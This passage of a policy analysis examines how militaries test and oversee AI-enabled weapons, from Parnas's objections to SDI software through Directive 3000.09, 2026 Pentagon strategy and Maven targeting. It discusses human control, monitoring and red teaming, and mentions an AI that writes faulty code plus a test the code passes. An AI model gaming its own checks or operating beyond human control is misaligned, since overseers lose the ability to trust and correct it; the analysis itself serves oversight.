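Some argue that operators do not need to follow a system's reasoning if it has done well in enough tests. Doctors relied on aspirin's record for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and armed forces could rely on a machine's test record in the same way. This would be most useful for decisions like triage or identifying aircraft, where nobody can write a simple limit for a monitor to enforce.

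Boothby objected that a system can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. An earlier dispute, in 1985, was about software that nobody could test in real use.

### The missile-defence software dispute

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, using weapons in orbit and on the ground. Its software would have to detect the launches, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets within about an hour. In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from the panel advising on this software. He was the first scientist hired by the programme known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. He did not object to military work and had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972.

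In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) starts from the point that engineers cannot infer how software will behave between tested values, as they can in the rest of engineering. An engineer who loads a beam with ten tonnes and then with 20 can infer what it will do at 15, because small changes in load produce small changes in the result. But a program may treat the value 15 quite differently from 14 and 16, and only a test at 15 will reveal a mistake there. Engineers also cannot test every input. A program that takes ten readings, each with 100 possible values, has 100 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 3,000 years.

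Programmers rely on trial and error. They release software once new mistakes turn up slowly enough to satisfy their managers, and correct the remaining ones while it is in use. Parnas had seen the armed forces do this too. Helicopters took programmers out to Navy ships, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Missile-defence software could not be corrected this way, because its first real use would be in a nuclear war, which would end before anyone could correct a mistake.

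He did not think mathematical proof could fill the gap. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and they showed only that a program met its specification. For missile defence, the specification would have to describe Soviet warheads and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack. He trusted expert systems even less than ordinary software, because their builders added a rule whenever the existing ones failed, which made the systems' behaviour hard to predict.

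The rest of the panel replied in December, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The group concluded that the software could be built with technology that could be developed in the next several years. But it conceded much of Parnas's case, agreeing that software of this size would contain errors and that a full-scale test was impossible short of war. It also thought the contractors' designs were unworkable. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first, and expected battle management to make up less than 5 per cent of the cost.

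The Eastport group proposed changing the design so that engineers could test it in parts. The contractors had closely followed an earlier study, whose model gave every sensor and weapon all the information it might need about the battle. The group preferred small clusters of satellites that would fight largely on their own. Tight coordination, such as making sure that two weapons did not shoot at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 per cent, so the system could do without most of it. Engineers could then test a small part and infer how the whole would perform. The United States already judged its nuclear missiles this way. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about 80 per cent of them to hit in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's.

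This handles complexity well, but it works less well against a fault that all the parts share. Satellites running the same software would misjudge a new decoy in the same way, however little they communicated. The Patriot clock error of 1991 was a fault of this kind, because it came from the software and not from anything peculiar to the battery at Dhahran. The group also wanted several simulators to check one another, which would catch programming mistakes but not a wrong guess about Soviet decoys that all the simulators shared.

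Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to study the question. Charles Seitz, who had put together the Eastport report, and Parnas both sat on the advisory panel for the office's report, *SDI* (1988). The office's conclusions were closer to Parnas's. It found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. It also noted that the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after years of use and correction.

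The programme's officials replied that they would be able to test the system adequately, and that the armed forces had deployed other systems, including Aegis, without testing them completely. Two months after the report came out, the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, so even a perfect test of the software would not have revealed the problem unless it also included a frightened crew and an airliner.

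The United States never built the full system, so no war settled the argument.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Armed forces can test most weapons before a war and use statistics to work out how much a run of trials with no failures proves. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*.

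| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 7 |
| 100 | 1 in 34 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the true failure rate were higher than the one in the second column, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. If one failure occurred, the testers would need more than 4,700 trials, instead of 3,000, to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

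Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure, which by itself shows only that it fails less than about once in 560 times. Few military systems have a test record this long. The learned agents in the X-62A flew only 21 times, and the team was rewriting the software throughout. Even if every flight had gone perfectly, the failure rate could have been as high as one flight in eight.

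The numbers are worse for Patriot. In 2003 its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or about one in 20,000. To show beforehand that the rate would be no higher, the Army would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake, more than the coalition flew in the war. This calculation treats every flight as one trial, although some never came near a battery and others passed several. An error rate that kills people can therefore be too low to measure in any affordable test.

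The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the testers leave out ambiguous contacts, half of which the system in the earlier example gets wrong. The system will pass 3,000 trials, and the testers will report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If an enemy then makes one contact in ten ambiguous, the system will fail 5 per cent of the time, 50 times the reported limit. Hawley found the same weakness in Patriot tests where crews made the old errors once events departed from the script.

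DOT&E's *FY 2012 Annual Report* (2012), from the Pentagon's operational testing office, called for statistical rigour in planning, running and evaluating tests. This helps because testers learn more from each trial by deliberately varying the difficult conditions than by repeating an easy trial, though they can only vary conditions they have thought of.

Engineers who understand a system need far fewer trials than the formula suggests, because the formula considers only the number of successes. With Auto GCAS, the engineers also know how the jet responds to a pull-up and where the ground is, and neither changes much from one valley to the next. They therefore have good reason to think that its failure rate is well below 1 in 560. Engineers have much less knowledge of this kind about an opaque learned model, so they have to rely more on tests, which are a weaker substitute for understanding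 when people understand little to begin with.

### Systems that do not follow a script

The Pentagon traditionally tested systems by repeating the same test and comparing the response with a written specification. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) explains why this works poorly for autonomous systems. An autonomous vehicle adapts its plan to what it encounters, so there may be several acceptable ways to complete a mission, and nobody can list them all in advance. The board wanted testers to judge whether the system achieved the mission's goal, to be able to predict the decisions it might make, and to collect enough data to check them.

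Prediction is the first of the three tests of comprehension, so the board was asking testers to understand the system to test it, although the board accepted that their predictions would always be uncertain.

Safety procedures on test ranges are most likely to cut a test short when the machine does something nobody planned, which is the behaviour testers most need to see. Ranges usually confine an unmanned vehicle to an area based on its scripted path. If it strays, safety staff often abort the test, and in many cases the vehicle is damaged or destroyed. Some ranges have given long-range missiles more freedom by calculating the risk to people and property instead. But this calculation needs a good model of how the missile can fail, and engineers could not model autonomous behaviour well enough to use this method for autonomous vehicles.

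Neural networks made testing harder. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, doubted in its 2017 report *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* that the usual methods of verifying and validating software would work on neural networks, and saw this as a possible roadblock to military use. In 2023 a National Academies study of AI testing in the Air Force recommended appointing a senior officer or official to take charge of that testing.

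The Defense Science Board's 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy* warned that systems that keep learning after their tests "will outgrow their initial verification and validation". Under the formula, a system that passes 3,000 trials and then retrains itself overnight counts as a new system with no trials. An enemy could also teach it the wrong lessons by feeding it misleading experiences.

The board proposed testing throughout a system's life. Simulation would run from the first design to the training of operators, who would also learn testing methods. Independent "red teams" would attack the system at every stage, as an enemy would. The board also suggested keeping a record of each machine's training so that its human teammates would know what it had experienced. Another option was to stop the system from learning once it was deployed. This keeps the test results relevant but removes the ability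 to adapt that made learning attractive.

Red teaming is probably the best of these ideas, because red teams look for the inputs an enemy would choose instead of sampling ordinary ones. But their results don't fit the formula. If a red team fails to break a system in a month, nobody can turn that into a failure rate, since the next team may be cleverer.

DARPA has paid for research on both halves of the problem. Its Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, looked for ways to keep checking learned systems while they operate, and supported Collins Aerospace's taxiway demonstration. Researchers can also prove, for some neural networks, that small changes to an input will not change the answer. Such proofs restore a little of the assurance that Parnas found missing in software, but they do not remove his objection to proofs, because nobody can write a specification for what an airliner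 looks like on every radar screen. DARPA's AI Quantified programme, which began in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do across classes of problems, including problems it has not been tested on.

### The case for speed

Testing takes time, and the advisers who wanted better testing also thought the Pentagon too slow. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2016 that "speed matters" in two ways. Autonomy lets a force decide faster than its enemy, and other countries have access to the same technology, so a force that adopts it slowly loses its advantage. The board's example was air operations planning, which often took several days and could not easily absorb new information. The Pentagon later asked the board to find ways to make testing faster and more efficient, the subject of the board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024).

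In May 2025 Pete Hegseth went further and cut the operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that much of its work was redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may have been redundant, but the office had reported the shortfall in Patriot training, which the Army had little reason to disclose.

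The rules for software have become more cautious. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers AI that writes software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the instruction describes such AI as a "significant force multiplier" but treats its code as "unverified input". The code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by hand, and a human must approve any change that affects safety or security. Developers remain accountable for the result and must record which models they used. Officials must check the performance of each AI-enabled capability before deployment and monitor it in use.

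The rule doesn't require anyone to understand the AI, which is sensible because reviewers can read the code it produces. They can't do this with a neural network that identifies aircraft. According to MeriTalk, the instruction also covers automated tests written by AI. If a model gets a requirement wrong, it may write faulty code and then a test that the code passes. Parnas similarly thought people could not be trusted to test their own programs adequately. The reviewers are likely to be the weak point, because AI can produce code much faster than people can read it, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct changes is in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operator.

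For weapons against drones, the emphasis is on speed. Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. According to ExecutiveGov, it changed how the Pentagon approves these systems in several ways:

- If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim or conditional approvals while the paperwork continues.
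- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and a request that goes unanswered for 30 days goes to Hegseth's front office.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth wrote that "small unmanned systems are the defining threat of our time", and that self-imposed restrictions would not delay protection against them. Drones had been flying over American bases without permission, and a base is undefended while it waits for a perfectly tested defence.

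This argument has some historical support. In 1991 the corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach Dhahran and arrived one day too late. Parnas's account of how software becomes reliable also supports early use, provided that people can find and correct the software's mistakes. Under the memorandum, a delivery succeeds only if operators have the training and permission to use the system lawfully and safely, a standard the Army did not meet with Patriot.

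How much testing an interim approval needs should depend on the harm the system does when it is wrong. A jammer that brings down a hobbyist's drone does little harm, so 60 trials without a failure might well be enough, even though the true failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. The same record would be alarming for a missile launcher beside a civilian airport. Reusing another service's test results raises a similar problem, because tests over an empty desert, even with no misidentifications, provide little evidence of how a system will behave near a flight path.

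The ban on repeated safety reviews depends on someone recognising a material change. That is fairly easy when engineers fit a new warhead. When they retrain a learned model on new data, the equipment looks the same but may behave differently in ways nobody predicted, so it would be safest to count every retraining as a material change. The Pentagon also learns from interim approval only if units record what goes wrong, as the Israelis did with Patriot's clock.

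## What do the rules require operators to understand?

Tests can show how often a weapon makes mistakes, but they reveal much less about whether its crew understands it. Armed forces have tried to ensure that understanding with written rules. Such a rule does little unless an inspector could watch a crew at work and conclude that the crew does not understand its system well enough.

For about 20 years, American air defence crews worked under an undefined legal requirement for "positive human control". Hawley found that officials thought they had met it if somebody was at the console. By that reading, even the Patriot crews that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 complied with it.

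In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley proposed a stricter standard called effective control. It requires operators to decide for themselves whether to fire, with equipment that gives them an adequate picture of the situation and enough expertise to interpret it. Both of the 2003 shootdowns would have failed this standard, because the crew that shot down the Tornado could not see the wider air picture and the tactical director in the F-18 case had lost track of the engagement mode. An inspector could have noticed the first crew's missing communications equipment before the first missile launch, and an exercise could have exposed the confusion about modes.

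### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule today is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. Its glossary does not define that phrase.

Judgement over the use of force is also different from understanding a machine. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing where, when and for how long to switch on a weapon, even if nobody could follow how it picks its targets. The directive deals with understanding in other provisions, which roughly match the three abilities that make up comprehension:

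| Ability | What the directive requires | Who must have it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what the system will do | An interface that clearly shows, for example, which actions the operator must take and which the system will take | Trained operators |
| Explaining why it acted | Technology and data that people can audit and explain, to a degree that suits the harm a mistake could do | "Relevant personnel" |
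| Telling when it is likely to be wrong | Training in the system's functioning, capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy interference | Operators and commanders |

The requirement for a clear interface is the easiest to check, because an evaluator can stop an exercise and ask the operator what the system will do next. A display that met it would have shown the tactical director that the batteries would fire as soon as their launchers were ready. It would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the battery crew's display was easy to understand but wrong. It showed the aircraft as a hostile missile heading straight for the battery.

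The requirement for explainable technology may not reach the crew at all, since "relevant personnel" could be the engineers who built the weapon.

The training requirement covers what the Patriot crews lacked, but it has no pass mark, and the services that buy the weapons certify their own operators. In 2006 the poor training of the Army's test crews did not stop the request to release new Patriot software. A service in the same position today could still certify its crews unless somebody outside it checked. Hawley doubts that anyone knows what "adequately trained" means for a person supervising a nearly autonomous system, because people are so bad at the job.

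The directive gives more detail about testing the machine. Testers must use realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts, look for unanticipated behaviour, and retest after software changes. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system on new data. Quick reprogramming makes faults easier to correct, but each correction may make the crew's knowledge out of date. The directive requires the services to review training only "periodically".

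### Which weapons get a senior review

The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's policy chief take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief at the first and the acquisition chief at the second. At the second review, the officials must verify that the weapon's interface and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgement. This is the directive's strongest check on the interface and training, because none of these officials works for the service that wants the weapon.

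Many weapons are exempt from the review, including those that engage only targets an operator has selected. Weapons that defend a manned base or ship on their own against very fast or very large attacks are also exempt, as long as an operator can intervene. Patriot's automatic mode fits this description. A new weapon built like Patriot could enter service without a senior official checking that crews understood its modes, even though crews have the longest record of misunderstanding this kind of weapon.

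The exemption exists because armed forces have used such defences for decades and often need them urgently. The requirements for interfaces, training and testing still apply to these weapons, but compliance depends much more on the service that wants to use them.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require officials to complete the review later.

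Software that is not part of a weapon falls outside the directive. The directive therefore probably does not cover a program that recommends targets to planners at a headquarters, although the program's recommendations may determine where bombs fall. According to Just Security, it is also unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

The same analysis describes a problem with weapons that an operator aims at a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. If a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, the directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. Even an operator who understands the drones well may therefore not know whether his approval covers those attacks.

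Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and explains how to get one approved. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities.

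### Principles in Washington, London, Brussels and Beijing

The directive also requires weapons that use AI to follow five principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". This is the Pentagon's most direct statement about comprehension, but a crew would find the requirement hard to fail. If an operator cannot explain why a neural network called an aircraft hostile, programme officials can reply that the operator's job does not require that much understanding, or that the operator is not among the relevant personnel.

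Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a similar principle in 2022, requiring that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. Including outputs matters because an operator has to judge one particular answer. The ministry also accepted that some learned models are hard to explain. For these, it must be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for them. This is a sensible way to handle a model that nobody understands, but it replaces understanding with a record of results, which Boothby objected to. In November 2024 the ministry issued Joint Service Publication 936, a set of rules on dependable AI, to put its principles into practice. It makes senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI, which should make it easier to find out who neglected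 a duty, though that person is unlikely to be the operator.

NATO's 2021 principle of explainability and traceability requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. The principle describes the software, so NATO's reviewers could consider an application understandable even if the crew using it did not understand it.

China has approached the subject through the definition of a banned weapon. At United Nations talks in Geneva in 2018, its diplomats proposed five basic features of lethal autonomous weapons:

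- They can kill.
- No human controls them at any point during a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They attack regardless of conditions and targets.
- They can learn from their surroundings and develop in ways that people did not expect.

The last of these concerns comprehension, since operators cannot predict a weapon that develops beyond its makers' expectations. But if a weapon must have all five features to count, any weapon with an off switch is excluded. That would exclude Patriot in automatic mode and nearly every other weapon an army would want. The definition also sets no standard for the operators of the weapons it excludes.

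### The case for flexible wording

American officials have defended the vagueness as deliberate. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level of human judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates, what the weapon does, how much time there is, and how it might fail.

There is a good argument against a single rule for all weapons. Requiring a person to approve every shot would leave a ship unable to defend itself against a salvo of missiles, while always accepting a quick glance at the screen would be too lax for a drone searching a town for one man. Technology also changes faster than policy. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on military AI would be outdated within six months.

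Weapons need different standards, but that does not explain why individual weapons have none. To use invented figures, the Army could include 20 friendly aircraft falsely labelled as hostile in a Patriot crew's exercises, and require the crew to question at least 15 of them while still engaging 95 per cent of the real missiles. Without the second requirement, a crew could pass by rejecting everything. A gun that shoots down small drones over an empty desert could have a much lower standard. The top-level policy could then keep its flexible wording while each weapon had a test that crews could fail.

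The directive already provides a way to do something like this, by ordering the Pentagon's research chief and its Chief Digital and AI Office to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the 2020 principles into practice, which would include traceability. Whether they do so depends on their priorities, which changed in January 2026.

### "Imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), which directs the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for the match between what a system pursues and what people want. If Hegseth meant it this way, he was accepting weapons and software that may not do quite what their users intend. But elsewhere in the strategy he uses "align"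 to mean making policies consistent, so he may only have meant that commanders should not wait until every office agrees.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, alongside contracting and hiring rules. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the department now treated such barriers as operational risks. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but it has its own waiver procedure and the strategy does not mention it, so it is uncertain whether the board could waive parts of it.

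Hegseth also wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, at every level of the armed forces. Operators learn from experience when a system is likely to be wrong. A newer model may avoid some of the old one's mistakes, but it may also be wrong in different situations. Three million military and civilian staff are due to get access to these models. Most will not use them for anything lethal, but the analysts who use them to look for targets could have to relearn the software's weaknesses several times a year.

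The strategy's "Responsible AI" section rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses, but it does not address what operators must understand. The strategy does not mention the 2020 principles, and so does not repeal them, but it orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The same office must measure how fast the department deploys AI and make the principles testable. It may well do the first job more thoroughly, since Hegseth's deputy receives a monthly report on it.

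### AI that starts the action

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document, the Pentagon describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a move to on-the-loop control, under which an attack can proceed even if the operator is distracted or undecided. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

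It also tells the armed forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The last three words weaken the warning, because automation bias happens while a human is overseeing the machine, as it did in 2003 with Patriot crews at their consoles. An officer could comply by assigning someone to monitor the system, without considering whether that person can tell a good target from a bad one. An appendix handles this better, stating that automation does not replace human thinking.

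The doctrine says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply any. Commanders remain responsible for what they attack. The doctrine sets no standard that a crew could fail to meet, though a commander could still be punished for a disastrous result.

Asked about the document, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets by itself. That can be true now even if the doctrine describes a different future practice. The Joint Staff said the changes came from several years of work, including exercises and wargames. They appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and Bloomberg could not establish whether the document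 drew on that war. The public cannot easily compare the versions because the latest one available is from 2018.

### The June memorandum

President Trump set out his own policy in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Unlike "appropriate levels of human judgment", these terms are defined.

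Controllability means being able to watch what a system does and the results, and to "take corrective action as needed". A crew with no display or no way to stop the weapon could fail this requirement. But the definition does not require the crew to act in time, or to know when action is needed. Patriot arguably met it in 2003, since operators could watch the engagement and abort a missile in flight. Directive 3000.09 is stricter about timing, because it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

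Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives. This is mainly a job for developers, who can do it without understanding the result. The X-62A's developers, for example, had to run tests to find out whether their training had worked. An operator in the field could supervise a highly steerable system without knowing how it had been steered.

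The memorandum does help operators in some ways. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to create a curriculum to teach staff to use AI and keep them up to date on its capabilities and limitations. It also requires contracts or other measures to prevent suppliers from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The context was a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models, but the provision has a wider use, because crews cannot learn about a change in their system if the armed forces do not know about it.

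Two people who had worked on earlier policy thought the memorandum was less radical than its language. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that it was not "a dramatic break" and that it emphasised the right things. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, also saw more continuity than change. Both had reason to look for continuity with their own earlier work, but the texts largely support their view, since all of them cover testing and human control.

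Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December the Pentagon had not published a new version, so the 2023 text was the latest public one. The directive may have changed anyway, because the April doctrine shows that the Pentagon can change important guidance without announcing it.

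### Two attempts in the Senate

Some senators want to put a standard into law, which would stop officials from waiving it on their own authority. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would define two appropriate levels of human judgement, based on the risk to human life if a weapon fails to act as designed. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk, and level 2 covers those that pose a moderate to high risk.

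These levels are categories of danger and do not describe anything a person must know or do. The bill attaches no extra duty to a level 2 weapon. It forbids the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which makes little sense if the levels are measures of risk. Sorting weapons by the harm they could do is a reasonable first step, but the bill does not go on to say what a crew must be able to do at each level.

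Other parts of the bill are firmer. Operators would have to keep the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. An approval would expire after three years, whereas the directive sets no expiry date. The operational test office would have to ensure that crews have training to understand a system's limitations and that they use that training.

But these requirements would not apply to supervised weapons that intercept fast or massed attacks, such as Patriot and Aegis. The directive exempts these weapons only from the senior review, while the bill would exempt them from its whole policy, including the sections on testing and training.

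The bill also allows a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, if the defence secretary finds it safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives. He must notify Congress, and any of its defence committees can block the weapon by objecting within 30 days. The provision reflects an unusually candid view that a human monitor may make a very accurate weapon worse. It also depends heavily on the comparison, which would need many realistic trials.

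The Senate Armed Services Committee took up similar ideas in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covered in July. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, or to plan attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgement, a phrase the bill does not explain in detail. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, along with details of its AI safety tests. These reports could matter more than how the phrase is defined, because Hawley's account of Patriot is one of the few detailed public records of how crews misunderstood a weapon, and regular reports would give Congress others.

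Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but thought it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of human decision-makers into law. Congress may not do so soon, because as of 17 November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint bill, and control of both was about to move from Republicans to Democrats, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

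### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, which would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that requires the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027.

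Its stated mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, with no mention of what their operators should understand. Still, one of the early deadlines may do more for operators than most of the rules, because it required the planners to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. The Army kept moving Patriot crews to other jobs, but a soldier who spent a whole career with autonomous systems would have time to learn when they fail. But a career in robotics is not the same as years on one system, particularly if the software changes every month.

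In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the planners also promised that competitions, exercises and combat would decide which systems the military buys in quantity. They added that the military would not declare systems "ready on paper", and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. A system could clearly fail this standard, and so could a crew if the exercises include situations in which the machine is wrong. If the exercises reward only the number of targets hit, a crew that trusts the machine completely will do very well, even though it could fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

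The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate committee's bill would create a similar command, with dedicated career fields and the authority to run its own operational tests. That authority would speed up testing, but the command would be judging weapons it wanted to use. The president can create a command without new legislation, though the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require it. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the defence bill as shaky.

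## What has happened since AI entered wartime targeting?

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, but the AI that has changed American targeting most is software that helps staff choose targets. The Maven Smart System gathers intelligence on one screen, labels possible targets and helps staff pick weapons for them. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On the same day, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing about 120 children.

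### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes the demonstration that won over the deputy defence secretary. For $120,000, a start-up had trained a model to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

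By the end of the year the team had installed its algorithms in Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. They later found that the software could sometimes help. During one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. The operators could probably tolerate these errors, because they were watching the same video and could check whatever the software marked.

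It was harder to judge what a detection meant. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but the detection did not show who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the survivor said he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

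Shabibi also looked at Somalia after Maven arrived and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians. According to the article's title, harm increased, but this does not show that Maven was the cause. The number of strikes that used its algorithms remains classified, and President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia the same year.

Google, an early contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Palantir, a data company, then built the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines drone video with satellite pictures, intercepted signals and other intelligence. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. In an exercise that summer, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), the software scanned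 satellite images and flagged a disused tank as a target for soldiers to confirm. Once they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, 267 of them on the busiest day. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people split these decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

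Probasco also gives the best public evidence that some users could tell when Maven was likely to be wrong. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed and told the developers, who improved it. These soldiers took part in exercises on a 90-day cycle, with the developers close at hand. Most users since then cannot have had that experience. CSIS reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and a company claim that the number had doubled every six months for over two years. If the claim is right, at least half of the users at any time in that period had been using the system for less than six months.

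### What users see of the reasons

On the Maven screen, a yellow box marks an object that a computer-vision model has labelled. When the user selects the object, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Since late 2024 Palantir has had an agreement to supply Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, on classified networks. Staff can use Claude to question the system in ordinary English. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the language models speed up the steps towards a decision but do not find the targets.

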